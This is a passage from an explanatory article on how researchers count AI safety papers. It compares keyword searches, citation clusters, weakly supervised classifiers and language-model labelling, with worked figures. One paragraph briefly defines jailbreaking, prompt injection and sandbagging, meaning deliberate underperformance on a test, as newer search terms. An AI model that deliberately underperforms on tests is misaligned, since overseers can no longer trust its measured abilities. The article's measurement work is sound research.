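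Adding an AND to a query can only remove papers, so it never raises recall, whereas an added OR never lowers it. A researcher who tunes a query for precision alone will therefore tend to add AND conditions and lose relevant papers. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their queries may have led to overestimates or underestimates.

These effects can be large. In *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, a pseudonymous essay for a forecasting contest, BellardiaLemonus searched arXiv for the exact phrase "AI safety" and found 67 papers from 2000 to 2022. Also requiring the phrase "deep learning" left 5. In Google Scholar, the same requirement only reduced the results from 265 to 149, probably because Google Scholar searches the full text of many papers, where a passing mention is enough.

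The essay also reports the outcome of a forecasting question that used a wider search, for AI safety, interpretability or explainability. This search found 560 arXiv papers between January 2021 and January 2022, about eight times as many as the phrase "AI safety" had found in more than two decades. BellardiaLemonus used the narrow phrase to estimate that arXiv had about 754 papers on artificial intelligence for every paper on AI safety, so that ratio mostly measures how often researchers write "AI safety", a phrase many people who work on interpretability don't use.

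### Ambiguous words, new words and missing words

Several central terms in AI safety have other meanings. "Bias" can mean unfair treatment, a systematic error in a statistical estimate, or a constant that a neural network adds during its calculations. A researcher can require a second word to narrow the meaning, as Juric and colleagues did, or leave the ambiguous word out.

Toner and Acharya (2022) left "distributional shift" out of the keywords for their CSET brief, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. The term refers to a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. A DeepMind document they drew on lists it as a problem that robustness research addresses, but they judged it too common across machine learning to be a useful keyword. Juric and colleagues used the term, but only in combination with "artificial intelligence" and either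 "generalization" or "safety". Both approaches exclude some relevant papers.

Vocabulary also changes over time. Roytburg and Miller's 2025 keyword list includes "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", two ways of getting around a language model's safeguards or instructions, and "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming on a test. None of these terms appears in the queries from 2020 or in the CSET brief's list from 2022. Anyone who reran the old searches today would miss papers that use only the newer terms, and so underestimate the field's growth. A recent list can lead to an overestimate if it leaves out terms that older papers used. Researchers may also use different names for the same problem. For example, Toner and Acharya searched for "scalable supervision", and Roytburg and Miller for "scalable oversight".

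Other papers are relevant but never use the field's terms. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that more research was going into using machine learning in safety-critical systems, such as cars, than into whether those systems were safe. They doubted they could list enough keywords to cover all of machine learning, so they searched 16 journals and conferences instead of a whole database. They looked for titles that contained both a machine learning term and "safety", "certification", "assurance" or "risk", and added relevant papers they already knew of.

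The researchers were surprised to find almost equal numbers of papers on the two kinds of research, with 38 on using machine learning in safety-critical systems and 36 on the safety of systems that contain it. They then realised that an engineer who uses machine learning to steer a car may never describe the car as safety-critical. To test this, they searched two transport conferences for machine learning terms alone, because safety matters for any vehicle. This time they found a large gap: in six years, one conference had published no papers on the safety of systems with machine learning components, and the other had published only a couple.

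The transport conferences differ from the original 16 venues in subject as well as in the query used, so the keywords may not explain the whole change. But a search that requires a safety word will find papers about safety more easily than papers that just build something potentially dangerous. Askarpour and colleagues would have drawn a more reassuring conclusion from the first search alone.

### Using citations to find papers with different wording

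Papers on the same problem often cite one another even when they use different terms. Toner and Acharya made use of this with CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters according to their citations. They used keywords only to find promising clusters, in four steps:

1. They chose three areas of AI safety and listed 25 keywords. For robustness, these included "adversarial example" and "safe exploration". For interpretability, they searched for "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". For reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people instead of receiving it directly, they included "human feedback" and "inverse reinforcement learning". Three general terms, such as "AI alignment", completed the list.
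2. They selected clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half of the papers were about AI. This left 42 clusters.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 that seemed to focus on a safety topic.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped clusters in which fewer than 40% of papers were relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

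The 5% threshold is deliberately low so that the method can find papers that contain none of the keywords but are connected by citations to papers that do contain one. Up to 95% of the papers in a cluster can lack every keyword. The reading in the later steps removes clusters that matched by accident. One of these, about spelling correction, probably matched because "error correction" was among the robustness keywords.

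A cluster comes as a whole, so the total includes irrelevant papers. The estimated share of relevant papers ranged from 96% in the largest cluster, on adversarial examples, to about 60% in the smallest, on people training robots. Applying these estimates to the size of each cluster gives roughly 12,400 to 12,700 relevant papers, or a precision of 81–84%. (The result is a range because the brief gives two different estimates for some clusters.)

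The same arithmetic suggests that the five clusters dropped in the last step contained about 530 relevant papers, a fairly small loss. An unknown number of other relevant papers were scattered across clusters that never made the shortlist. Toner and Acharya give the example of reward learning papers in a general reinforcement learning cluster.

Toner and Acharya also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, in which people discuss AI safety by name. They judged 41% of the papers relevant, and the cluster included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But fewer than half of its papers were about AI by CSET's measure, so it failed the second step. They describe the cluster in an appendix and leave it out of their count of AI safety research.

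Clusters are also harder to reproduce than keyword searches because new papers bring new citations, which change the clusters. CSET made a major update to the map before the brief came out. The eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, so Toner and Acharya could only list the most similar new ones.

A search can do without keywords entirely. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a search that began with about 350 papers, which the language model Claude had found directly or through existing lists. The search then expanded to every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000 in all. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently considered AI safety research. This method avoids having to choose keywords, but its results depend on the first 350 papers. A new line of research that rarely cites them would be hard to find, and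 according to the post, blog posts and work not on arXiv are underrepresented.

### Sorting papers by counting keywords

Roytburg and Miller used keywords twice, first to find papers and then to divide them between safety and ethics. They took terms from surveys of each field, and two graduate researchers, one with expertise in safety and the other in ethics, reviewed the lists. The paper reports 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords but prints only 81 and 82, so nobody could repeat the search exactly from the paper alone.

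Of 102,329 conference papers, 11,831 matched at least one keyword. Many of these were irrelevant, probably because the keywords included "testing", "validation" and "facial recognition". The language model then kept 6,442 papers, a little over half, whose main topic it classified as safety or ethics.

Without this second filter, NeurIPS would have seemed to publish about twice the share of safety and ethics papers that ICLR and ICML did, although the three conferences publish similar research. About 13% of NeurIPS papers matched a keyword, compared with about 6% at the other two. After the filter, the figures were 7% at NeurIPS, 6% at ICLR and 5% at ICML.

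To sort the remaining papers, Roytburg and Miller gave each one a score:

score = safety keywords matched ÷ (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. For example, a hypothetical abstract describes using interpretability to find the parts of a language model responsible for gender bias, and then a debiasing method that also improves transparency. It matches one safety keyword ("interpretability") and three ethics keywords ("gender bias", "debiasing" and "transparency"). Its score is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25, so the paper is mixed.

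The same research would be classified differently if the paper used different words. Replacing "interpretability" with "analysis of internal activity" would give a score of 0, and the paper would be classified as pure ethics. Keeping "interpretability" but replacing the three ethics keywords with "correcting harmful associations" would give a score of 1, or pure safety.

With this method, Roytburg and Miller classified 44.6% of the papers as safety, 45.9% as ethics and 9.5% as mixed. These percentages depend on which words are on which list. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, although researchers often use both to describe the same work. "AI transparency" is on the safety list, but a simple text search would also find "transparency" inside it, so any paper containing that phrase would count as mixed.

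The length of the lists matters too, because each extra keyword is another chance of a match. If a word added to the safety list appeared in 20% of the 2,959 pure ethics papers, about 592 papers would move from ethics to mixed. The mixed share would nearly double, from 9.5% to 18.6%, and the ethics share would fall to 36.7%, not counting any new papers the word brought in. The near tie between safety and ethics may therefore be partly due to the similar length of the two lists.

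Roytburg and Miller's language model also assigned each paper it kept to safety or ethics. They could have used those labels instead, which would have taken the context of the words into account. But their prompt offered no mixed category, which they needed to study work that connects the two fields.

### Looking for the missed papers

A researcher can estimate a search's recall by collecting relevant papers another way and checking how many the search finds. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. But the safety and ethics papers came from the reference lists of the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. Papers cited in those surveys are more likely than others to use the surveys' vocabulary, so recall on the whole corpus was probably lower. The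 language model applied after the keyword search could only remove papers, so it could not recover any that the keywords had missed.

The same test gave false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. These rates are hard to reconcile with the actual search because the unrelated papers came from NeurIPS, where only 13% of all papers matched any keyword. The test may have counted ethics papers that contained safety keywords as false positives, and vice versa, or it may have searched more of each paper's text. Either way, the rates can't measure how often the keywords matched ordinary machine learning papers.

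Searching only titles keeps out papers that mention safety in passing, but it can miss safety papers whose titles don't contain the search terms. Delaney and colleagues searched titles when they counted company safety papers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They used a program to collect arXiv papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They also went through posts on the three companies' websites by hand. An example of a paper that a title search could miss is one that proposes a better sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into more understandable parts. Such a paper might not use the word "interpretability" in its title.

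Arthur Conmy followed his comment about missing Google DeepMind papers with a list of three interpretability papers on arXiv, two forum posts that he considered comparable to an Anthropic update in the dataset, and two more papers that would qualify under a generous definition. Adding all seven would raise interpretability's share of the dataset from 24% to about 30%.

The IAPS researchers replied that most of the papers had matched neither search. They accepted this as a limitation but declined to add the papers, because that would be ad hoc and would treat the companies inconsistently. They had counted as a paper whatever each company called one, and Anthropic's website had linked to its update as a paper.

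This policy is reasonable, since Conmy had checked only one topic at one company. But applying the same rule to every company doesn't guarantee that the search will find the same share of each company's safety papers. A company that lists more of its work on its website, or whose researchers choose more conventional titles, will seem to do more safety research. It would be fairer to add the missing terms to the search and rerun it for all three companies.

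Conferences devoted to a subject offer another way to test keyword searches, because nearly all of their papers should qualify. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that a keyword search of six conferences found 1,521 responsible AI papers in 2025, up 19% from the year before. Security and safety was the largest of four topics, with 641 papers. The topic counts add up to 1,756 because a paper can belong to more than one topic.

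Two of the six are the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT, yet Stanford HAI's keyword search classified only 55% of AIES papers and 67% of FAccT papers in 2025 as responsible AI. Roytburg and Miller used a long list of keywords and a language model, and kept about 92% of the papers from each conference between 2020 and 2025. If a similar proportion was relevant in 2025, Stanford HAI's search missed about 40% of the relevant papers at AIES and about a quarter of those at FAccT.

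Subject matter may explain some of this difference. Stanford HAI tracks privacy, fairness, transparency and security or safety. A paper on automation and employment might fit none of these, but Roytburg and Miller had keywords for it. The result also may not apply to the four general conferences in the count, where about 8% of papers matched. Most papers there are about something else, so finding out how many relevant papers the search missed would require reading a large sample of those it rejected.

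## How are classifiers trained on hand-labelled papers, and how accurate are they?

A trained classifier can take many words into account at once, so a paper doesn't need one particular term to count as AI safety. One simple and common type is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the text (such as how often a word appears) by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

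probability of safety = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. A paper counts as a safety paper if its probability is above a chosen threshold. The formula is always the same, so classifiers differ mostly in where their examples came from and who decided which examples were safety papers.

### How ETO built its classifier

According to ETO's *Documentation* for the merged corpus, the work went as follows:

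1. Staff gathered articles that might be about AI safety. Some were articles already classified as AI, and others were recent articles from relevant conferences, workshops and open-source repositories.
2. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of these articles and labelled each one as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.
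3. Staff added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and divided the whole collection into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
4. Using the development set, they wrote 83 labelling functions, which are rules that suggest a label for an article.
5. They combined the suggestions into "weak" labels for the training set.
6. They trained a logistic regression on the weak labels, with software choosing the settings, and tested it against hand labels in the validation set.

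So the final model learned from the rules' output, and the hand labels served to choose the rules and test the result.

Of the 83 rules, 69 matched keywords, text patterns or date ranges in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. The other 14 depended on which cluster of similar articles an article belonged to. Staff wrote some rules, and the Snorkel Flow software suggested others. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development set.

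ETO describes the types of rule but doesn't list the rules themselves, so the exact effect of the date rules is unknown. If a rule treats older articles as less likely to be about safety, the classifier may learn to overlook early work, which would make the field's growth look faster than it was.

### How weak supervision combines rules that disagree

Snorkel Flow is a platform for weak supervision. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *Snorkel*, describe a system of this kind, in which each rule votes for a label or abstains. Three figures summarise how a set of rules behaves:

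| Measure | Meaning | ETO's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of articles on which at least one rule votes | 99% |
| Conflict | Share of articles on which rules vote for different labels | 10.5% |
| Label density | Average number of votes per article | 5.329 |

About five of ETO's rules voted on an average article, and 78 abstained. Most AI articles aren't about safety, so the rules' 99% coverage implies that many of them voted "not safety".

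The simplest way to settle a conflict is a majority vote, but this gives a poor rule as much influence as a good one. Suppose three invented rules vote on every paper, each voting "safety" if the abstract contains certain words and "not safety" otherwise. An abstract about making speech recognition more robust and trustworthy in noisy rooms gets these votes:

| Rule | Looks for | Accuracy | Vote |
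|---|---|---|---|
| A | "robust" | 60% | Safety |
| B | "trust" | 60% | Safety |
| C | "harm", "unsafe" or "failure" | 90% | Not safety |

A majority vote gives "safety" by two to one, but weighting the votes by accuracy gives the opposite answer. Rules A and B vote for safety and are each right 60% of the time, so each vote multiplies the odds of safety by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Rule C votes against and is right 90% of the time, so its vote divides the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If safety and non-safety papers are equally common, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9 = 0.25, or one to four. The weak label is therefore a 20% probability of safety, and the classifier trains on that probability instead of a yes or no.

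Most of the training papers have no hand labels, so Snorkel estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree with one another. Suppose that rules A and B agree on 52% of papers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 58%. Subtracting the share of disagreements from the share of agreements gives margins of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. If the rules make independent mistakes, equally often on safety and non-safety papers, each pair's margin is the product of the two rules' own margins (the share of votes a rule gets right minus the share it gets wrong). C's margin is therefore the square root of 0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04, which is 0.8, so C is right 90% of the time, assuming it is right more often than wrong. The same calculation gives 60% for A and B. Snorkel fits a statistical model to all the votes together, but it relies on the same information.

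Rules that make the same mistakes can ruin the estimates of the rules' accuracy. In an extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five rules are right 99% of the time and make independent mistakes, while five others are right only half the time but always give the same answer. A model that assumes independence would estimate the accuracy of the bad rules at 100% and the good ones at 50%. Snorkel can look for such correlations and adjust for them. Keyword rules are especially prone to this because related terms often appear in the same abstract. ETO's minimum precision gives some protection, since a rule that is right only half the time shouldn't meet it.

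Weighting the rules' votes probably made little difference to most of ETO's weak labels. Weighting can reverse a majority vote only when the rules conflict, which happened on about a tenth of the development set. On nearly all the other articles, the rules that voted agreed. The quality of the training labels therefore depended mainly on the quality of the rules, and less on how their votes were combined.

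A classifier trained on the weak labels can recognise papers that none of the rules cover. If abstracts with the word "interpretability" often mention "neurons" too, the classifier can learn to use "neurons" as evidence. Ratner and colleagues saw this in a medical project to find drugs and chemicals that cause diseases. None of their 33 rules could label a sentence about a patient whose muscle disease appeared after a dose of magnesium, but a neural network trained on the rules' output identified it correctly.

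Weak supervision also makes a definition easier to change, because researchers can edit the rules and rerun them without rereading thousands of papers. This would have suited ETO, whose staff revised their definition over several rounds.

### What ETO's test scores mean

For safety articles in the validation set, ETO reports 73.1% precision, 79.8% recall and an F1 of 76.3%. It also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for all other articles, so the F1 for the other articles must be about 88.7%.

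These scores are enough to work out roughly what happened in the test. For every 1,000 hand-labelled articles, the results would have been:

| | Staff: safety | Staff: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: safety** | 246 | 91 | 337 |
| **Classifier: not safety** | 62 | 601 | 663 |
| **Total** | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the test articles were safety articles, whereas ETO puts the share in all AI research at about 2%. The false-positive rate was 13% (91 ÷ 692). The rate must be lower for AI research in general, or the classifier would mark more than 13% of all AI articles as safety. It was probably higher in the test because staff chose articles that might be about safety, so even the ones they rejected were often close to the subject. For example, an article on faster image compression is much easier to reject than a safety workshop article on prediction errors.

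The classifier may also miss a larger share of safety articles in general engineering journals than the 20% it missed in the test. Some of the test articles came from safety-related venues, and some of the classifier's rules used the venue to identify safety articles.

ETO doesn't say how many hand-labelled articles were in the validation set. If it divided them in the same proportions as the rest, the set had about 420 articles, including about 130 on safety. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move precision or recall by about seven percentage points in either direction.

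The reconstruction also shows that the 74% minimum was easier to meet for rules that voted "not safety" than for rules that voted "safety". If the development set had a similar mix of papers, a rule that voted "not safety" at random would have been right about 69% of the time, only slightly below the minimum, while one that voted "safety" at random would have been right about 31% of the time.

### How high can a score go when people disagree?

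ETO tested its classifier against staff labels. Other researchers at the same centre agreed with those labels on only 75% of the articles both groups read, so even a classifier that applied the definition perfectly would have scored well below 100%.

How far below depends on why people disagreed. Suppose every article has a correct label and each person makes independent mistakes at the same rate, *e*. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

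(1 − e)² + e² = 0.75

This gives an error rate of about 15%, so a perfect classifier would match one person's labels on about 85% of articles. In the reconstructed test, the ETO classifier matched the staff labels on 847 of 1,000 articles, which is also about 85%.

Alternatively, half the articles might be clear and the other half so ambiguous that people label them at random. Two people would again agree 75% of the time, on all the clear articles and half of the ambiguous ones. But even a perfect classifier would then match only 75% of the labels, and ETO's classifier matched more.

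The classifier probably scored so well partly because it learned how ETO's staff tended to decide unclear cases. Staff chose the rules by comparing them with their own labels, and the test used labels from the same group. If staff usually counted borderline articles on robustness as safety research, for example, a classifier that did the same would score higher, even if the other CSET researchers disagreed. The 256 articles with two labels may also have been harder to classify than the rest, or people may have labelled them before the definition was final.

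If 31% of those 256 articles were about safety and both groups used the label equally often, their 75% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.42, which corrects for agreement by chance. Scoring one group's labels against the other's would have given an F1 of about 60%, well below the classifier's 76.3%. So a classifier can match one group's labels more closely than a second group using the same definition does.

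A much higher score against the same labels wouldn't necessarily mean a better classifier. Better labels would help more. If three people labelled each article and the majority decided, an individual error rate of 15% would fall to about 6%, provided their mistakes were independent. Extra labellers wouldn't help where the definition is unclear, because people could still interpret it differently.

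### Learning from the field's own bibliographies

Researchers can train a classifier on papers that people in the field have already collected, instead of writing a definition and labelling a new sample. Riedel and Deibel (2020) compiled one such collection, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, to help donors assess safety organisations and to give later surveys a starting point. It covers research on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

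They asked safety organisations for lists of their publications, emailed some individual authors, searched Google Scholar, and went through existing reviews. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of formal research that 17 organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. About 570 other items were older, less formal or from elsewhere.

Unlike ETO, which defines safety papers by their subject, Riedel and Deibel defined them by their motivation. A paper had to be "directly motivated by" the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well, and had to contribute something substantial to it. They excluded papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern, because far too many papers were merely relevant to safety, including most work on adversarial examples. Papers didn't have to mention transformative AI, because some researchers worked in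 places where the subject seemed too strange to mention. Riedel and Deibel therefore often had to infer the motivation, which they acknowledged was subjective.

A commenter who had worked on robustness pointed out that the bibliography included a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors from DeepMind, but omitted another from the same year that had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. Hendrycks was the first author of both. Riedel agreed that the list favoured safety organisations, especially small ones, which tended to answer emails. He added the missing paper and several others, but expected to remove them at the next review because their motivation was too near-term. He said he would also remove most of DeepMind's similar papers.

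The commenter also worried that judging motivation could mean judging an organisation's reputation. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit focused on AI risk, wrote about mathematically verifying neural networks, its papers would probably qualify, while the academic papers that had made the subject productive might not. Riedel accepted that this could happen, partly because MIRI would explain the connection to transformative AI. He thought it would be most consistent to exclude both sets of papers.

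These choices affected later classifiers. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) started with *AI Safety Papers*, a website for exploring Riedel and Deibel's database. They added papers from two other bibliographies, an alignment newsletter and their own searches, and removed papers they judged off-topic, which left 707 papers on arXiv. They also collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment.

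Kirchner and colleagues built a classifier because something looked wrong with their data. The number of arXiv papers in the collection fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising, so they suspected that they had missed recent papers. They proceeded as follows:

- **Features:** A language model called SPECTER converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar numbers. A logistic regression used these as its features.
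- **Examples:** The 707 alignment papers were the positive examples. The negative examples were 1,679 arXiv papers that the alignment papers cited but that weren't in the collection themselves.
- **Test:** They trained the classifier on 80% of the papers and tested it on the other 20%. They also tried it on 1,000 papers about quantum physics and on posts from the Alignment Forum.
- **Threshold:** They scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category and accepted those above 75%. They chose this figure after looking at the scores of forum posts and at individual papers.

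The test gave an AUC of 0.75, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper would score higher than a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirchner and colleagues call this performance good, although the classifier would put a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. They don't report precision or recall at the 75% threshold. The classifier reliably rejected the quantum physics papers, but that is a much easier task than separating alignment from the rest of AI.

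The classifier then selected 4,621 papers from arXiv's AI category, about six and a half times as many as the original collection. The number of papers per year now rose as quickly as the number of forum posts, as Kirchner and colleagues had expected. This is weak evidence that the selected papers were about alignment, because the numbers could also have risen if the classifier had selected a constant share of a fast-growing AI literature.

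The 75% threshold is also less strict than it sounds. About 30% of the papers used to build and test the classifier were alignment papers, and the logistic regression scores reflect that proportion. If only 2% of the papers in arXiv's AI category were about alignment, a paper that scored 75% would have about a 13% chance of being one of them. This assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities for the original mix of papers, and that the other AI papers resembled the negative examples. Papers with scores close to 100% would be much more likely to be about alignment.

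The classifier's positive examples of alignment research came from bibliographies compiled by one community. If these left out a university group's work on robustness, that work couldn't be a positive example. Any of it that an alignment paper cited became a negative example, without anyone having to decide that it wasn't about safety, and the classifier learned to reject similar papers. The forum posts reinforced this effect, since Kirchner and colleagues used them both to choose the threshold and to check the results.

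A classifier like this can help find new papers that members of the same community would recognise as theirs. It's less suitable for testing whether the community has overlooked relevant work elsewhere, because it is trained on labels that repeat the community's earlier oversights.

### The "TAI safety research" task in RAFT

Riedel and Deibel's bibliography also became a test for language models. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) assembled *RAFT*, a set of 11 classification tasks that people might give a research assistant, such as detecting complaints in tweets or unfair clauses in contracts. One task, "TAI safety research", was to decide whether an item belonged in the bibliography. Each method got 50 labelled examples and written instructions, then had to label another 1,639 items.

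The instructions repeated Riedel and Deibel's rule about motivation and their other conditions. An item had to contain substantial work on safety as well as AI capabilities, address researchers instead of the general public, and meet a very low standard of quality, but it didn't need peer review. The instructions generally excluded papers on self-driving car safety and generally included papers on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI.

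The human baseline came from crowd workers, who had the same instructions and examples. They first labelled 20 of the 50 examples as a qualifying test, and those with at least median accuracy could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 100 items from the test set, and the most common answer counted. Alex and colleagues report these macro-averaged F1 scores:

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
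| GPT-3, with examples | 65.6% |
| GPT-2, with examples | 61.2% |
| Crowd workers | 60.9% |
| GPT-Neo, with examples | 60.5% |
| AdaBoost | 55.6% |
| BART, without examples | 46.9% |
| GPT-3, without examples | 36.2% |
| Same label for every item | 34.4% |

AdaBoost is the closest of these to a traditional text classifier. It combined 100 small decision trees that used counts of words and phrases of up to five words. The others, apart from the crowd workers and the last row, are language models of the time.

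None of the scores are high. The last row implies that about 52% of items had the more common of the two labels, so guessing at random would score about 50%. GPT-3's lead over the crowd workers is uncertain, because they labelled only 100 items, and a different 100 could easily have changed their score by several points. ETO's 82.5% doesn't show that its classifier was better than these, because the definitions, papers and amounts of labelled data were all different.

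Alex and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers did badly because the task requires expertise in AI safety research, but the labels also had problems. Riedel told the commenter that he was a layman, and he and Deibel acknowledged that they had undoubtedly made mistakes in applying their criteria. The 50 examples, which Hugging Face hosts as *TAI safety research*, include a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom on how often cosmic disasters destroy planets. It is labelled "TAI safety research", although its abstract doesn't mention AI. Several other items have no abstract, so a labeller would have had to judge their motivation mostly from the title, author and publication.

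*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced T-Few, a way of training a language model on a few examples. T-Few averaged 75.8% across the benchmark's 11 tasks, compared with 73.5% for the crowd workers, and was the first method to beat them. This average doesn't show how well T-Few recognised safety research, and neither score measures how well experts would have done.

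Before the main test, Alex and colleagues tried different prompts for GPT-3 on the 50 labelled examples. On the safety task, replacing a generic prompt with specific instructions raised the score only from 46.2% to 48.0%. Replacing random examples with ones that resembled the paper being classified raised it from 48.0% to 69.6%. Fifty papers are too few for precise comparisons, but GPT-3 seems to have benefited much more from seeing how people had labelled similar papers than from the written instructions.

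## How do language models sort papers, and how often do people agree with them?

To sort papers with a language model, a researcher writes a definition of AI safety into a prompt, adds a paper's title and abstract, and asks for a label. The ETO classifier got its definition less directly, through rules that staff had tested against hand labels. With a prompt, a researcher can change one sentence of the definition, rerun the model, and get different labels for thousands of papers the same day.

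According to ETO's *New features*, CSET used weak supervision to classify AI safety papers, but for two newer topics, large language models and chip design, it used a chain of prompts to have a commercial language model classify potentially relevant articles. CSET checked the model's results against articles that experts had labelled, and judged the results about as reliable as those of its earlier methods.

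Comparing a trained classifier with a prompted model can be misleading if their definitions differ. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used both to find papers involving AI. The prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 80% of the papers that the trained classifier did. But the trained classifier also counted papers that treat AI as a subject, such as one on how to regulate it, so at least some of the missing 20% are due to the difference in definition rather than to mistakes.

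### How a prompt sets the boundary

Roytburg and Miller publish the full prompt they give the model. It defines AI safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended, and lists topics that count, including robustness, interpretability and corrigibility. It gives a paper on making language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of what to include, and one on protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats as an example of what to exclude. It also excludes papers that only apply AI to another field, and datasets or surveys that contribute nothing new to safety or ethics. The model returns a yes or no, a category, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason.

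Any of these parts can change which papers are classified as AI safety. Because "robustness" is on Roytburg and Miller's list of topics, a paper on a new attack against an image classifier could be included. If they had replaced that word with Silva and Oduro's rule, which counts attacks on narrow vision models as reliability research, the same paper would probably be excluded.

Silva and Oduro's labels differ most from Roytburg and Miller's where many papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. Silva and Oduro report that the two sets of labels agreed on 97% of matched papers at the ethics conference FAccT, but on only 37% at NeurIPS, where some papers used the vocabulary this way. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for instance, a system avoids actions for which it has little data, which may have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

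### The three-conference tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, has the simplest design of the large studies. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

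The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored it on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addressed safety. Papers with low scores still count towards the 2,328, but anyone who wanted a stricter total could count only the papers that met a minimum score.

The tracker's makers published their prompts, their data and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can easily look up and dispute individual decisions. However, the write-up reports no test against hand labels, so the precision and recall of the safety label are unknown.

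The tracker's makers revised the prompt until they considered the classification fair by their own criteria. That probably improved the labels, but it can't replace a test. A prompt should do well on the papers it was adjusted to suit, so a fair test needs different papers. It also needs some of the 53,466 papers that the model didn't label as safety, because checking only the safety class can't reveal safety papers that the model missed.

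A language model's published reasoning can't replace hand labels, because a plausible explanation can persuade the person checking it. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a language model's scores, they agreed with the scores considerably more after reading the model's explanations. This may be partly because the explanations helped them notice details they had overlooked, and partly because the explanations persuaded them.

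### Silva and Oduro's screen and centrality gate

Silva and Oduro sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash screened all 69,290 papers and put each in one of the four classes described earlier. They tuned this screen for recall by telling the model to choose ethics or safety whenever it was unsure. The second stage could remove papers the screen had wrongly kept but could not recover those it had wrongly dropped.

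In the second stage, another version of the model received each remaining paper with a prompt of about 4,100 words, including worked examples of difficult cases. It rated how central safety or ethics was to the paper:

- 1 for a side note;
- 2 for a goal as important as the paper's other goals;
- 3 for the primary goal.

Papers rated 1 left the study. This gate removed almost a third of the safety papers:

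| | Ethics | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the screen | 5,202 | 3,172 | 8,374 |
| Confirmed by the gate | 4,226 | 2,182 | 6,408 |
| Share confirmed | 81% | 69% | 77% |

Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the screen cost about 81% less than using it on every paper. But the second stage couldn't change a paper's label. If a "safety" paper seemed to be about ethics instead, the model could only record this in a separate field.

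The gate mostly repeated a criterion from the screening prompt, which had already told the model to choose safety only if it was at least as important as the paper's other goals. Even so, 990 of the 3,172 safety papers (31%) failed the gate. The gate's prompt was longer and, unlike the screening prompt, didn't favour doubtful papers. It also went to a different version of the model, which could reason before answering. The published results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the failures.

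The gate affects the estimated growth of AI safety even more than it affects the total. Silva and Oduro found that the confirmed share of papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year, and concluded that the lenient screen hadn't created the upward trend. The share does rise either way, but a constant gap makes a much greater difference when the share is small. The confirmed share rose about 13-fold, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Adding the gap back gives a screened share of 2–2.5% in 2020 and around 8% in 2025, a three- or fourfold rise.

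These figures imply that at most about a quarter of the screened safety papers passed the gate in 2020, compared with about four-fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro attribute this rise to safety papers becoming more committed to safety. A definition based on today's frontier systems may also fit older papers badly, so that the model was unsure about more of them and the screen kept them by default. Either way, the rise is evidence against the suspicion that researchers have increasingly been adding a sentence about safety to unrelated papers, because that would have lowered the share passing the gate.

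### A second model with the same prompts

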